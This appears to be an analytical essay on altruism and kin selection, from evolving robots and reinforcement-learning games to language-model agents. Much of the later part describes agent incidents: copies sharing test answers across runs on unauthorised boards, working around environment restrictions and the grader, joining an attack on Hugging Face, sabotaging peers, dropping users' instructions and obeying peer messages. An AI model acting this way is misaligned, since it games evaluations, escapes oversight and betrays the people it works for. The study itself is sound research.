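where *G* is the probability that another member of the helper's group is genetically identical to it, and *P* is the same probability for the population as a whole. Two animals can have almost all their genes in common and still have a relatedness of zero, if everybody else has those genes too.

Suppose a tenth of a population carries a gene for helping a partner. Every animal would have 5 offspring without any helping. An animal that helps has 1 fewer, and its partner has 3 more.

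| Relatedness | Chance that a helper's partner helps | Chance that a non-helper's partner helps | Helper's offspring | Non-helper's offspring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 4.30 | 5.30 |
| 0.25 | 32.5% | 7.5% | 4.98 | 5.23 |
| 0.5 | 55% | 5% | 5.65 | 5.15 |

Helpers do better than non-helpers only if *r* is above *c*/*b*, which is one third here. They lose an offspring each time they help, but at high relatedness they meet other helpers often enough to make up for it. This works even if no animal recognises its relatives or returns a favour.

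### Robots that could give their food away

Biologists can rarely measure *b* and *c* in real animals. In *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011) simulated robots so they could set both values themselves.

Eight small robots pushed eight food items towards a white wall. A robot that delivered an item could keep it for a reward of *c*, or share it, in which case the other seven divided a reward of *b* equally. Each robot's 33 genes set the 33 connections of a small neural network, which steered the robot and determined whether it shared.

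Each population had 200 such groups. Waibel and colleagues drew genomes for the next generation from the whole population, and robots with more food were more likely to contribute. They controlled relatedness by cloning. Eight clones gave a relatedness of 1, seven clones and one outsider gave about 0.75, and eight robots picked at random gave 0. They also tested two levels in between, and combined each of the five levels with five ratios of cost to benefit. They ran each of the 25 combinations in 20 separate populations for 500 generations.

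Sharing became common when *r* was greater than *c*/*b* and rare when *r* was smaller. When the two were equal, the robots gave away about half their items on average, as they had at the start, and the populations diverged by chance.

This is good evidence for the rule because a robot's score depended only on the food it kept and the food others gave it, so feeding its clones earned it nothing. The rule also held even though many mutations had large effects, while the usual derivations assume small ones. But Waibel and colleagues made every shared item worth the same, regardless of how many others the group shared. Information often isn't like this, since a second report of the same fact may be worth nothing.

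The result also depended on robots competing with the whole population. If each group had instead supplied exactly eight robots to the next generation, however much food it collected, sharing could not have spread at any level of relatedness. In a group of seven sharers and one selfish robot, the selfish one would have ended up with the most food and the most descendants, and the group's larger total would not have given the group any extra descendants. GRPO creates similar competition when it grades copies against each other.

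### When does a signal about food evolve?

Giving away food is simpler than giving away information, because information can also mislead. In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007) studied this with simulated colonies of ten robots in an arena with a food source and a poison source. Both sources gave off red light, and a robot could tell them apart only at close range. Robots could emit blue light, which others could see from a distance.

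Emitting light did not itself disadvantage a robot, but attracting others to the food did. Only eight of the ten robots could fit around the food, and they sometimes pushed each other away.

Floreano and colleagues formed colonies of either clones or unrelated robots, and bred the next generation from either the best 20% of individual robots or all the robots in the best 20% of colonies. They ran each of the four combinations 20 times, again for 500 generations, and compared the results with those from colonies whose blue lights they had disabled.

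| Colony members | What was selected | Effect of being able to signal | How often robots signalled at the poison, where that system evolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clones | Best colonies | Colonies found more food | 82.3% |
| Clones | Best robots | Colonies found more food | 18.3% |
| Unrelated | Best colonies | Colonies found more food | 24.0% |
| Unrelated | Best robots | Colonies found less food | Not applicable |

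Either relatedness or colony selection was enough for useful signals to evolve. Selecting the best individual robots still favours signalling among clones, because the robots that benefit carry the same genes as the signaller. When robots are unrelated, selecting whole colonies favours signalling because the signaller's genes succeed or fail with the rest of the colony's.

Without either, the robots tended to emit light far from the food. Most populations were still attracted to blue light, so the signal drew robots away from the food and reduced competition there. Floreano and colleagues call this signal deceptive. The word describes its effect, since a network of 30 connections has no intention to deceive.

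Selecting whole colonies has a drawback too. When the lights were disabled, unrelated robots selected by colony found less food than robots in any other treatment. This is probably because colony selection copies a good colony's worst robots along with its best, much as a shared reward credits agents that contributed nothing.

A group with no conflict of interest can still get stuck with a signalling system that is useful but not the best available. Among clones selected by colony, 12 of the 20 populations evolved to signal near the food and eight near the poison. Food signallers performed about 30% better, but no population switched from one system to the other in the last 200 generations. A robot that changed its signal would have misled colony-mates that still responded to the old one.

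### Robots that stopped giving themselves away

In *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) looked more closely at unrelated robots that compete as individuals. They used nearly the same arena but began by forcing every robot to emit light at random.

Even random light was informative. As the robots got better at finding food, more of them gathered around it, so more light came from there, and other robots evolved to follow the light. The robots weren't signalling in any useful sense, but they could not feed without revealing where the food was. The notes that OpenAI's agents left for themselves were also informative by accident.

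Mitri and colleagues then let light emission evolve. The light became more informative at first, as before, and was most informative at generation 16. After that, robots that stayed dark near the food had fewer competitors and left more descendants. By generation 46, the light had lost most of its information.

Lighting up near the food never disappeared completely. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of robots never did it, but 11.2% did it more than half the time. Mitri and colleagues attribute this to feedback. As the light becomes less informative, fewer robots follow it, so a robot that still lights up attracts less competition and loses less. Selection against lighting up then becomes too weak to eliminate the behavior.

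Some sharing can therefore survive among competitors because it harms the sharers very little, so its presence does not show that anything favours it. In the experiment, a robot's competitors benefited for all 500 generations when it could not withhold information, and much less when it could.

### Guilt, envy and evolved motives

The robots' genes fixed their behaviour for life. Agents trained by reinforcement learning are closer to language models, because their behaviour changes in response to reward. Researchers often test whether such agents cooperate in "social dilemmas", games in which each player does better by acting selfishly but all of them do worse if everyone is selfish.

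In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) found that ordinary learners did badly at two five-player games that have since become standard. In Cleanup, players earn a point for each apple they collect, but apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clean a polluted river, which earns no points. In Harvest, apples grow back only near other apples, so players that pick too fast destroy the supply.

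Hughes and colleagues changed what the agents learned from. An agent lost reward according to how far the others were ahead of it, which they compare to envy, or how far it was ahead of the others, which they compare to guilt:

*U* = own reward − *α* × (average lead of others over it) − *β* × (its average lead over others).

Suppose an agent has 6 apples and the other four have 10, 6, 2 and 2. The players ahead of the agent lead it by a total of 4 apples, or 1 when averaged over all four others. The agent leads the players behind it by a total of 8, or 2 when averaged the same way. With *α* = 5 an envious agent receives 1 instead of 6, and with *β* = 0.05 a guilty agent receives 5.9. The games apply the penalty at every step to a running total of recent rewards, so even the small guilt penalty adds up.

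In Cleanup, two agents in groups of five guilty agents regularly cleaned the river, and the whole group collected more apples. But nearly every agent had to be guilty, because selfish agents could easily exploit the others. In Harvest, a single envious agent could protect the apples by fining players that took too many, but the fines used up much of what the group gained.

In a simpler game, one agent had all the apples and could press a button to send its uneaten ones to another agent. Pressing it could only lower the first agent's own count. Ordinary learners did not press it, while agents whose reward included a guilt penalty did so significantly more often. Giving was a sacrifice if we count apples, but not necessarily if we count the reward the agent learned from, because giving also reduced its guilt penalty.

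Hughes and colleagues had written guilt and envy into the reward by hand. In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018) asked whether such motives could evolve. They gave each agent a tiny "reward network" that turned all five players' recent rewards into an extra reward for that agent. During play, the agents learned from their own reward plus this extra one, while a slower process of selection copied and altered the reward networks.

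| Reward network | Who played together | What the network was selected for | Result in Cleanup |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per agent | Random players | Its own agent's score | No better than ordinary learners, which scored about zero |
| One per agent | Players that had recently cleaned similar amounts | Its own agent's score | Very good |
| One for all five players | Random players | The group's total score | Very good |

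Grouping similar agents together did not help when they lacked reward networks, so it could not replace the motive to cooperate. But agents that were neither grouped this way nor selected for their group's score evolved selfish motives. The robot colonies showed the same pattern, although these agents were learning throughout.

The experiment makes the problem easier in one way, by letting every agent see exactly how much reward the others have received. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) trains agents to cooperate without observing each other's rewards.

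A group can score well without its agents holding back for each other's sake. *Gossip Agents* (2026) describes earlier work on a version of Harvest in which players could temporarily remove each other from the game. The learners eventually preserved the apples by shutting out competitors.

### Writing kinship into the reward

Researchers have also used Hamilton's rule to design agents. Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, gave 64 learners invented genomes, each a different combination of six genes with two possible values. Every pair of learners played a game in which helping took *c* from the helper and gave *b* to the other player. Each learner's reward was its own result plus the other player's result multiplied by the fraction of genes they shared.

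The learners started helping those for which this fraction was greater than *c*/*b*, as Hamilton's rule predicts. Without the added term, they all stopped helping. The agreement is less impressive than for the food-sharing robots, because here the designers had built the rule into the reward.

The fraction of matching genes isn't quite the same as Hamilton's relatedness. Two of these learners picked at random match on about half their genes, so a learner will help an average stranger whenever *b* is more than twice *c*, even though Hamilton's relatedness between them is zero.

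This kind of reward favours sacrifices in large groups much more than team spirit does, because it adds up the other agents' results instead of averaging them. In the earlier test with 1,200 agents, a weight of just over 0.04 on each of the other agents' results would be enough to reinforce volunteering, whereas team spirit had to be above 0.98.

Other engineers define relatedness without genes. *Hamilton's Rule for Enabling Altruism in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) bases it on the agents' tasks and goals, and *Collaborative Altruistic Safety in Coupled Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) extends the approach to agents that may accept extra danger to protect more critical neighbours. Under such a definition, two copies of one model with unrelated tasks might not count as kin.

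### Are copies of one model kin?

Relatedness compares the recipient with the rest of the population, so copies of a language model don't automatically have a relatedness of 1, even though their weights are identical. If the whole population consists of copies, *G* and *P* are both 1, and the formula gives 0/0. It therefore doesn't show that copies should help each other whenever *b* is greater than *c*. Selection also can't spread helping if there are no non-helpers to replace.

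Costly sharing can spread if someone chooses between different versions of a model. Suppose developers run many copies of versions A and B and keep whichever version passes more tasks. Any copy working alone passes 20% of the time, and reading others' findings adds 10 percentage points. Copies of A post their findings, which lowers their own chance of passing by 0.1 points, while copies of B only read.

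| | A's pass rate | B's pass rate | Version kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each version has its own message board | 29.9% | 20% | A |
| Both use the same message board | 29.9% | 30% | B |

A's copies are identical to each other in both cases. With separate boards, only other copies of A benefit from their posts, so the developers' choice rewards posting. With one shared board, A's posts help its rival just as much, and the developers end up choosing the version that uses others' posts without contributing any.

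Policy gradients have no direct equivalent of relatedness because they don't copy whole agents. The closest equivalent is the weight that an agent's reward gives to other agents' results. Developers choose this weight, and it need not depend on how similar the agents are. It is zero even between perfect copies if each agent is rewarded only for its own run, and it can be one between completely different models under full group reward.

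Even if developers train with per-run credit, slower selection may still act on the training method, as it did on the reward networks of Wang and colleagues. Developers might keep the method that gives the best overall pass rate. If the runs can communicate, that choice could favour methods that produce helpful agents, even if the developers never intended it.

Even when selection favours helping, clones may not discover how to help. In *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature*, simulated robots evolved to help when paired with clones and to avoid helping when paired with unrelated robots. But in *To Cooperate or Not to Cooperate*, clones could hunt small prey alone or large prey together, and populations that started by hunting small prey switched fully to hunting together in only 4 of 30 runs. Language models have an advantage because they have already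 learned from human writing what cooperation looks like.

In *OpenSocialJax*, the most direct recent test of copies, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) put teams of five instances of the same language model into harder versions of Cleanup and Harvest, where the agents also had to discover hidden rules. They tested eight models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol, without training them on the games. Each team played the same layout five times, and each agent kept notes between rounds.

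Identical weights did not make the agents cooperate reliably. In Cleanup, fewer and fewer agents did the cleaning, and in Harvest, every team eventually used up the apples. Even the strongest model, which wrote about the dilemma in its notes, did not solve it. Each game had only three layouts, so small differences between models mean little.

Guo and colleagues also mixed different models in one team. One cooperative agent kept the river clean enough for everyone, though this lowered its own score, but no single agent could save the apples in Harvest. An experiment in which an agent risks its own run is more like cleaning the river than saving the apples, because one agent can take the loss and all the others can use the result.

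But the agents in *OpenSocialJax* could not send each other messages. Part of the Cleanup task was to find out which pairs of tools removed which kinds of waste, and each agent learned this only from its own attempts. No agent in any of the five-agent teams discovered all the combinations.

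## Do other groups of language-model agents pool information or bear costs for each other?

Weeks before the July message board appeared, another large group of OpenAI's agents was leaving messages on public websites, mainly an old German-language wiki for software developers. In collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, published on 4 September 2026, Sydney Von Arx and three other researchers described about 18,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The researchers believe this group was separate from the one in July. Almost all of its activity ended on 22 June, and OpenAI has since acknowledged the episode.

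### Answers for the runs behind

The agents were taking a timed test, usually of five related questions. One agent had almost 16 minutes for the first question, then a break of about 43 minutes, and then only 65 seconds for the next question. Many agents received the same questions at different times. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) describes how an agent that had reached its fourth question wrote down its questions and answers so that an agent still on its second could prepare. Agents also posted useful links and parts of a large American education dataset. Some posts were about ways around the restrictions on their environments.

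An agent that posted an answer gave up only a little time, which it could have spent preparing for its own next question. The sharing still looks generous, because the agents it helped were usually behind it in the same test and had no answers to offer in return. Neither the summary of findings on collusion.wiki nor its list of what the agents did includes an agent giving up its own run. The closest example is the "heartbeats" that agents set up to discover when they would be terminated. A heartbeat is a regular signal that stops when its sender stops. An agent can't see its own signal stop, so only others could learn from it, but sending the signal didn't end the agent's run any sooner.

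Each answer an agent posted may have weakened the reinforcement of its own success. This would have happened if the test was part of training and OpenAI graded copies against each other on the same questions. It would not have happened in an evaluation, and Von Arx and her colleagues could not tell which kind of test it was.

The public record also doesn't include the agents' reasoning, which only OpenAI has. An agent that posted its answers may have been trying to help others, keeping notes for itself, or following the example of earlier posts on the page. OpenAI says unauthorised communication often began with agents keeping notes for themselves.

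### What the wiki's records can show

De Marzo and colleagues found that copying accounts for much of how the agents behaved on the wiki. They studied 1,201 usernames that had written on pages about the test. A page that took up a fifth of the list of recent edits had about a one-in-five chance of being a newcomer's choice. Newcomers also built their usernames from pieces of recent ones, such as "Scout" and "Helper". When two forms of a word competed, the probability that an agent wrote form A was roughly

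*μ*(A) + (1 − *μ*(A) − *μ*(B))*ρ*,

where *ρ* is the share of form A already on the page, and *μ*(A) and *μ*(B) are the probabilities of writing each form whatever the page contains. For example, agents that saw only "#4" as a name for the fourth question still wrote "R4" 5% of the time.

This explains where agents wrote and how they phrased it, but not why they contributed, because the model starts with agents that have already decided to write.

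Agents may not even have copied each other. Lütje (2026), in *The Mechanics of a Swarm*, used the wiki operator's log of page requests to check what agents might have read before writing. Some newcomers used a common marker that did not appear on the first page they wrote on. Of these, 40.2% had earlier requested another page that contained it, compared with 31.7% of newcomers that didn't use the marker. Lütje withdrew an initial interpretation that the marker had spread from agent to agent, partly because agents with shared habits could produce the same difference.

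Some agents in the log may also have been free-riders that read the answers and contributed nothing, which METR's searches of the July transcripts were not designed to find. Of the 7,254 names in the log, 2,578 were never used to save an edit or even open a form for one. But an agent could use several names, and Lütje estimates that only about 876 runs were behind the coordination. The log records requests, so we can't tell from it whether a page arrived or whether an agent used it.

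It isn't clear that the sharing helped anyone. Lütje estimates that the first report of a question appeared a median of up to 3.4 hours before later agents reached it, which should have been a large advantage. But in the 510 cases where he could trace progress through the test, he found no robust link between coordinating and getting further. He could easily have missed a useful effect, because the agents' scores are not public and very few agents can be shown to have received an answer to a question they had not yet reached.

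Other groups may have done the same. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reported that volunteers had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a school chemistry class. Most of the finds consisted of only a handful of posts, and much of the activity had not been independently confirmed. As of 10 September, OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki.

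Models other than OpenAI's have also shown this behaviour. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson recounts a report by the UK AI Security Institute that copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate across evaluation runs and used accounts that other agents had created.

### Anthropic's quarrelling and cooperating agents

Anderson also cites an Anthropic experiment in which agents sabotaged each other, which seems hard to reconcile with the July group's behavior. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (13 August 2026) describes the experiment. Three copies of the same model each had to convert one program into a different programming language, without knowing about the others at first. They soon assumed that the others were deliberately getting in their way, and began disabling each other's accounts and stopping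 each other's work.

Across 120 trials per model, 98% of the Mythos 5 trials ended in a truce, while most trials with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

Only one language could win in this setting, so an agent could succeed only if the other two failed. On the July message board and the wiki, by contrast, agents could help each other pass without failing themselves. The sabotage therefore shows what copies do when their instructions conflict, but it is little evidence of whether they share when their tasks are compatible.

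In several of the Mythos 5 trials, the agents agreed to hold a contest to decide which language performed best. The losers then handed over the program and abandoned their users' instructions. As in the July sacrifices, agents gave up their own tasks under an arrangement with their peers. But the losers were settling a conflict that could have prevented anyone from finishing, and agents had some reason to think they might win. One agent looked for a test that would seem neutral while favouring its own language.

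Another of Anthropic's experiments comes closer to testing whether agents pool information. Groups of four agents had to choose between two options, such as candidates for a job. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, but each agent also knew something the others didn't, and together these private facts pointed to the right one. Across 400 discussions per model, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right.

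The agents in this test had nothing to lose by sharing, so self-interest can't explain the failures. In Anthropic's account, groups settled on an answer too early and failed to communicate new evidence. A group can therefore be eager to share and still overlook a crucial fact, which makes it less surprising that the July agents sent tens of thousands of messages without correcting their belief about the grader.

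Anthropic also gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to search 15 software projects for security flaws. The group using Mythos Preview found 266 flaws while producing 27 million tokens (the short pieces of text that language models read and write). Agents working separately found 21 with 6.5 million tokens. But about half of the flaws the group found were in places where the separate agents had not been told to look, and without those, the two methods performed about equally well per token. Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets.

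These agents developed their own tools and specialities, but Anthropic had asked them to review each other's work. They also shared a single goal, so an agent that helped another had no separate task to neglect.

### Who pays for the help?

Agents sometimes help each other without being asked directly. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) tested this with agents that worked on their own tasks but could see a shared channel. Researchers told the agents to send requests only to administrators, and those making requests obeyed. But agents in charge of the relevant resources carried out requests they noticed in the channel anyway. These favours stopped completely when the researchers instead told agents to change only what their own tasks required. The resource owners still completed all their own tasks, so their success in this experiment didn't depend on the favours.

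Agents can also fail to help when helping requires no sacrifice. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) explicitly told agents to cooperate in an environment where helping neither benefits nor harms the helper, and they describe cases where the agents did not. Differences between agents in such a test can't be explained by their willingness to make sacrifices.

In *From Solo to Social Learning* (2026), each agent tries to maximise its own reward and has one budget for both learning from others and acting. To use a skill that another agent has worked out, the recipient must spend part of its own budget choosing that agent and interpreting what it finds. The agents did build on each other's skills, but a group of them did no better than independent learners that spent the same number of tokens. Reading 63,000 messages also uses budget, so some of the July agents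 may have spent more on the message board than its contents were worth to them.

Training can make agents share more, and the habit can carry over to other tasks. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) rewarded three language models for sharing, requesting and using facts in a simple exercise with a table of ratings. Afterwards, all three shared more and used more of what their teammates told them, and they scored higher on average on seven collaboration tasks they had not trained on, although many communication failures remained. The method requires calculating the value of each piece of information, which is possible in a toy exercise but much harder in open-ended work.

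### Attempts to recreate the July events

Researchers reproduced some of the contact between agents in *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026). Agents asked others for help much more often after the researchers added a line to their instructions stating that they had been trained to collaborate. The paper calls this possible "crude evidence" that actually training agents to collaborate could increase unwanted coordination. The evidence is crude because a model can follow a description of itself without having learned anything new.

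*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) found that one line in the agents' configuration was enough to start them coordinating on a shared message board. The line listed the board, but nobody had assigned the agents to use it, and no rule forbade messaging. The difference from a comparison condition was statistically significant (*p* = 0.0003). The experiment recreates an agent finding a board and joining in, which is easier than inventing one, as the founder did in July.

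Neither result shows whether the agents would risk their own tasks for the others. According to METR, the July group often reached its milestones because some agents took that risk.

### Giving up money in social dilemmas

Many more experiments give language models a choice between their own payoff and the group's. The sacrifice in these games is usually money or points.

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, tested groups of 4 to 256 players. They had Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each write strategies that were either selfish or collective and then turn them into code. Hundreds of players could then take part without a language model making every decision. In one of the three games, each player chooses in every round whether to keep one unit or contribute it to a fund, which doubles all contributions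 and divides them equally. In a group of 4, a player gets back half a unit from its own contribution, and so loses half. In a group of 256, it gets back less than 0.01, although the other players together gain almost 2.

Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the models and attitudes that earned more. In larger groups, selfish strategies came to dominate and the players as a whole did badly. The researchers had told the models whether to be selfish, so this is evidence about which strategies imitation selects, as in the robot experiments, more than about how the models behave by default.

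*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) compared nine freely available models with people who had played the same game. In one version, 625 players each had four neighbours and made one choice that applied to all of them. For each cooperating neighbour, a player earned 7 by cooperating or 10 by defecting, and no one earned anything from a defecting neighbour. A player with four cooperating neighbours therefore gave up 12 of a possible 40 by cooperating.

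The models' levels of cooperation differed widely despite identical payoffs. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues chose Llama 4 for a more detailed comparison with people because it came closest to the human average. Its agents cooperated 29.1% of the time on average, compared with 36.8% for people. But individual people varied much more, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points against 7 for the agents. The averages are similar partly because of how the model was chosen, but agents running on another model they tested also varied little. Copies that behave so alike could have trouble settling on a single volunteer.

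Some models also give when giving helps no one. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) ran 3,950 games with five models: GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.20, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Six players each started with 40 units and could put 0, 2 or 4 into a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reached 120, everyone kept what they had left. If it didn't, a catastrophe might destroy all their savings. Players got nothing back from the pool, so its only use was to prevent the catastrophe.

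| Risk of catastrophe if the target is missed | Expected payoff each if all give a fair share of 20 | Expected payoff each if nobody gives |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 40 |
| 10% | 20 | 36 |
| 50% | 20 | 20 |
| 90% | 20 | 4 |

Four of the five models gave about the fair share at every risk above zero, and four of the five also gave when the risk was zero. At zero risk, a player that gives 20 units halves its own payoff. This is not altruism in the biological sense because nobody benefits, though the contributions look the same as those that save the group at 90% risk.

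The original instructions called the pool a "climate account" and told players that the group "must" reach the target. Neutral wording made little difference, but telling players that only their own payoff mattered reduced giving at zero risk for most models. Only GPT-5.6 Luna moved from giving little at low risk to giving the fair share at high risk. Several of the others still gave about the same amount, even though they could correctly work out which option paid better when asked separately.

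Within any one group, a player that gives less than another has a higher expected payoff unless the catastrophe is certain to take everything. In simulations by Huynh and colleagues, imitation within a single group of six favoured the model that gave least. In larger populations with randomly mixed groups, imitation favoured a fair-share model at moderate and high risk, because groups with that model avoided the catastrophe more often.

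More information doesn't reliably help groups of language-model agents. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026) let identical agents see each other's past actions in six games, but not send messages. Groups with more information tended to do worse in games that rewarded free-riding or punished crowding, but not in games where each agent's interests broadly matched the group's.

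### What the games leave out

Players in these games are told the payoffs in their instructions. The July agents had to estimate how likely their runs were to pass and how much a test might help the others, and those that thought they were poisoned badly misjudged their chances of passing. A model's behaviour under known payoffs may be a poor guide to what it does when another agent assures it that its run is already worthless.

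Knowledge, unlike money, can also be shared without being divided. In the game with the shared fund, one contribution creates two units however many players there are, so each player's share shrinks as the group grows. If a useful finding raises each reader's chance of passing by one percentage point, it adds 0.03 expected passes among 3 other agents and 2.55 among 255. Large groups, which look least promising in money games, may therefore gain the most from shared knowledge.

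An agent also keeps a finding after passing it on, whereas a player loses any unit it gives away. The effort and risk lie in finding something out, which is why the wiki agents could share answers with little effort, while the July volunteers had to risk a run to get their results.

Finally, players who give in these games survive the round and may benefit from what others do next. In Huynh and colleagues' game, giving is most like ending a run after the outcome is settled, when no further contribution can bring a return. Two of the five models kept giving even then. But a player could lose at most 4 of its original 40 units in any round, whereas a July volunteer whose computer crashed before it submitted lost its whole chance of passing.

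## Why did the agents of July 2026 help at their own expense?

OpenAI has explained why its agents began writing to each other, but nobody with access to the internal model has explained why some of them gave up their own runs. OpenAI's technical report attributes the incident to impossible tasks, models that keep working for a very long time, and messages that led models away from their goals. The models' persistence, if anything, makes the sacrifices harder to understand. OpenAI found that its models rarely gave up on any ExploitGym task, yet some volunteers risked attempts they could have continued.

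At least six explanations are possible. Some concern the model's training and others concern what an agent believed during its run, so several could be right at once.

### Training on a shared score

Suppose OpenAI trained copies of the model in groups of five, let each copy submit its own answer, and credited every copy with the number of correct answers in the group. On easy tasks, each copy would do best by working on its own. On tasks too hard for one copy, the group would do better if the copies tried different approaches and told each other what they found. A copy whose approach failed could still earn 4 points if its report let the other four succeed. This training would produce a model that looks for other agents when it is stuck and accepts the failure of its own run if that helps them enough.

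Neither habit benefits an agent in an isolated evaluation, but a trained model tends to do what worked in training, whether or not it still works.

This would account for much of what happened in July, including the agents' excitement at finding each other ("OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board"), their work on other agents' tasks, and the experiments they ran at risk to themselves. It also has some support from OpenAI, which trains its frontier models to work together through an official collaboration tool. OpenAI believes that communication through improvised channels arose "due to generalization from training with the multi-agent collaboration tool", where collaborating was beneficial. Training then reinforced the behaviour, which OpenAI thinks made the agents in July more likely to think of a message board.

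But this statement is about communication, and it leaves open whether collaborating in training raised an agent's own score or its team's. In the official setting, a model starts a few subagents and divides one task among them, so a subagent may have no graded answer of its own to give up. To teach the model to sacrifice its own score, OpenAI would have had to train agents that were each scored individually and also earned credit from the others' scores. It did this with its Dota 2 heroes, and it also used team rewards in a game of hide-and-seek, but those systems were not language models. Nothing public shows that it did so with the internal model.

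One passage in METR's report bears on this directly, though it is hard to interpret. An agent considering whether to help B, apparently a peer, asked itself whether B's success would somehow improve its own score. METR's paraphrase omits whatever came next and resumes with the agent reasoning that helping would be altruistic and that it had a large budget. The agent might have taken the answer for granted if training had always pooled the scores, but it would have had little reason to ask if training had never pooled them.

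A milder version of the explanation is that training alongside other agents is enough, even without group reward, because copies that help each other at little loss to themselves do better than copies that don't. This works if a developer compares whole groups and keeps the better one, but a policy gradient that credits each run separately doesn't make that comparison.

Anthropic's agents sabotaged each other when they met unexpectedly, but this doesn't show that smooth cooperation must come from special training, because those agents had incompatible instructions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 has also coordinated across evaluation runs, and no more is known about how Anthropic rewards its agents in training than about how OpenAI does.

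### Orders from peers

A subagent has to carry out whatever its leader assigns. Working out how the assignment serves the whole project uses budget and adds little if the leader is competent. Training may therefore produce subagents that do as they are told without asking why. If such an agent later finds a message board full of assignments, it may follow them as it followed its leader's, even when they come from strangers and harm its own task.

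An ant follows scent trails without tracking whether its work helps the queen reproduce, and parasitic beetles and slave-making ants exploit this to get work out of other species' colonies. Similarly, an agent might end its run because a message called for it, without weighing what anybody would gain. This explanation doesn't require the model to have given up a score of its own in training.

METR thinks agents may have taken requests and assignments on the board as instructions. One researcher pointed out to METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which could explain this. The habit may also be older than the July board. In the only transcript METR saw from before OpenAI wiped the earlier messages on 6 July, an agent found an earlier board on 26 June, noticed that agents with different tasks were trying to help one another, and seems to have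 discussed instructions from an agent it described as coordinating. OpenAI has since said that its agents are not discerning enough about whom they collaborate with, and that it is building training tasks to teach them to distrust unauthorised instructions.

The clearest evidence of obedience is KAM1196A's remark "We should obey collective", which it made before promising to risk its run. But unlike a subagent with one leader, an agent on the board could get orders from anybody, and the orders often conflicted, so a rule of obeying messages would not have told it which ones to obey. Agents also chose their own projects. When it first saw the board, one agent reasoned that "maybe we should join" one of the projects under way. Three quarters of the agents whose motives METR tagged had joined the attack on Hugging Face without any sign of an assignment.

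### Little to lose

Most of the volunteers whose situation is known were near the end of their budgets, thought they were poisoned, or both, so helping may not have changed their own scores. This explanation has the advantage of not requiring unusual training, because per-run credit doesn't discourage an act that leaves the agent's score unchanged.

It also fits the agent that withdrew. 49903 judged the evidence for the answer it already had to be more than 90% strong, according to the reasoning that METR quotes. It therefore had something to protect, and it dropped its experiment to protect it. (Some readers of METR's report have assumed that 49903 had a live chance because it had never seen an illegitimate answer. The passage suggests the opposite, since the answer that 49903 trusted was one that the group had worked out illegitimately.)

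The trouble is that a low cost doesn't give an agent any reason to act. An agent with nothing to lose could just as well have stopped, or spent its last computation on one more attempt at its own task. A simple rule shows what is missing. Suppose an agent helps if

*wB* + *v* + *h* > *p*,

where *p* is its own expected loss, as before, and *B* is the others' expected gain in passes. The weight *w* is how much the agent's behaviour responds to other agents' passes compared with its own, *v* is what it expects to get back, and *h* is the pull of an order or a habit. Having little to lose makes *p* small, but something on the left must still be above zero.

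The size of *p* determines how much we can learn about the left side from a case. Suppose the others gain 0.2 passes in total, and the agent gets nothing in return and isn't acting on an order or out of habit. If it stands to lose 0.002, it helps when *w* is above 0.01, so almost any concern for others is enough. If it stands to lose 0.10, *w* must be above 0.5. If it stands to lose 0.90, *w* must be above 4.5, whereas full group reward corresponds to a *w* of only 1. Volunteering to give up a nearly worthless run is therefore weak evidence for group reward, and also for obedience, because a very slight influence of any kind would have produced the same act.

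The value of *p* that matters here is the one the agent believed. Poisoned agents may have lost a great deal, but acting on a mistaken estimate of that loss can't show that they were willing to accept it.

### Something in return

Much of the agents' work on the board also served their own interests. A general way past the grader would have helped every agent that believed its task was impossible, including the one that found it. METR's figures on motives support this, since nearly all the agents it classified wanted information about the grader or access to it.

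Even some of the experiments in which a volunteer risked its own run could have benefited that volunteer, because a successful experiment on the task environment might have made its own task possible to pass. An agent with little to lose might take that risk for purely selfish reasons, and the benefit to others would be a by-product.

Agents could also hope for favours in return. METR found few trades, but a favour does not require an explicit bargain. GSTX[big] warned DUPB not to take a risk and, in the same message, asked it to explore a related problem. JAN183411, which became one of the main coordinators of the attack on Hugging Face, gave a self-interested reason and an altruistic one in the same passage. It reasoned that it might find records of earlier attempts at its exact task, and that since it had a large budget, it could also "help broader ecosystem".

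Self-interest does not, however, explain the cases that look most like sacrifice. Agents that arranged for a report to arrive after their submission knew they would not be there to use it, and one had checked whether it might still be there. The "permadeath" volunteer thought the grader might fail it even if its test succeeded, and wrote, "For our own, no way fix."

### Helping other copies of itself

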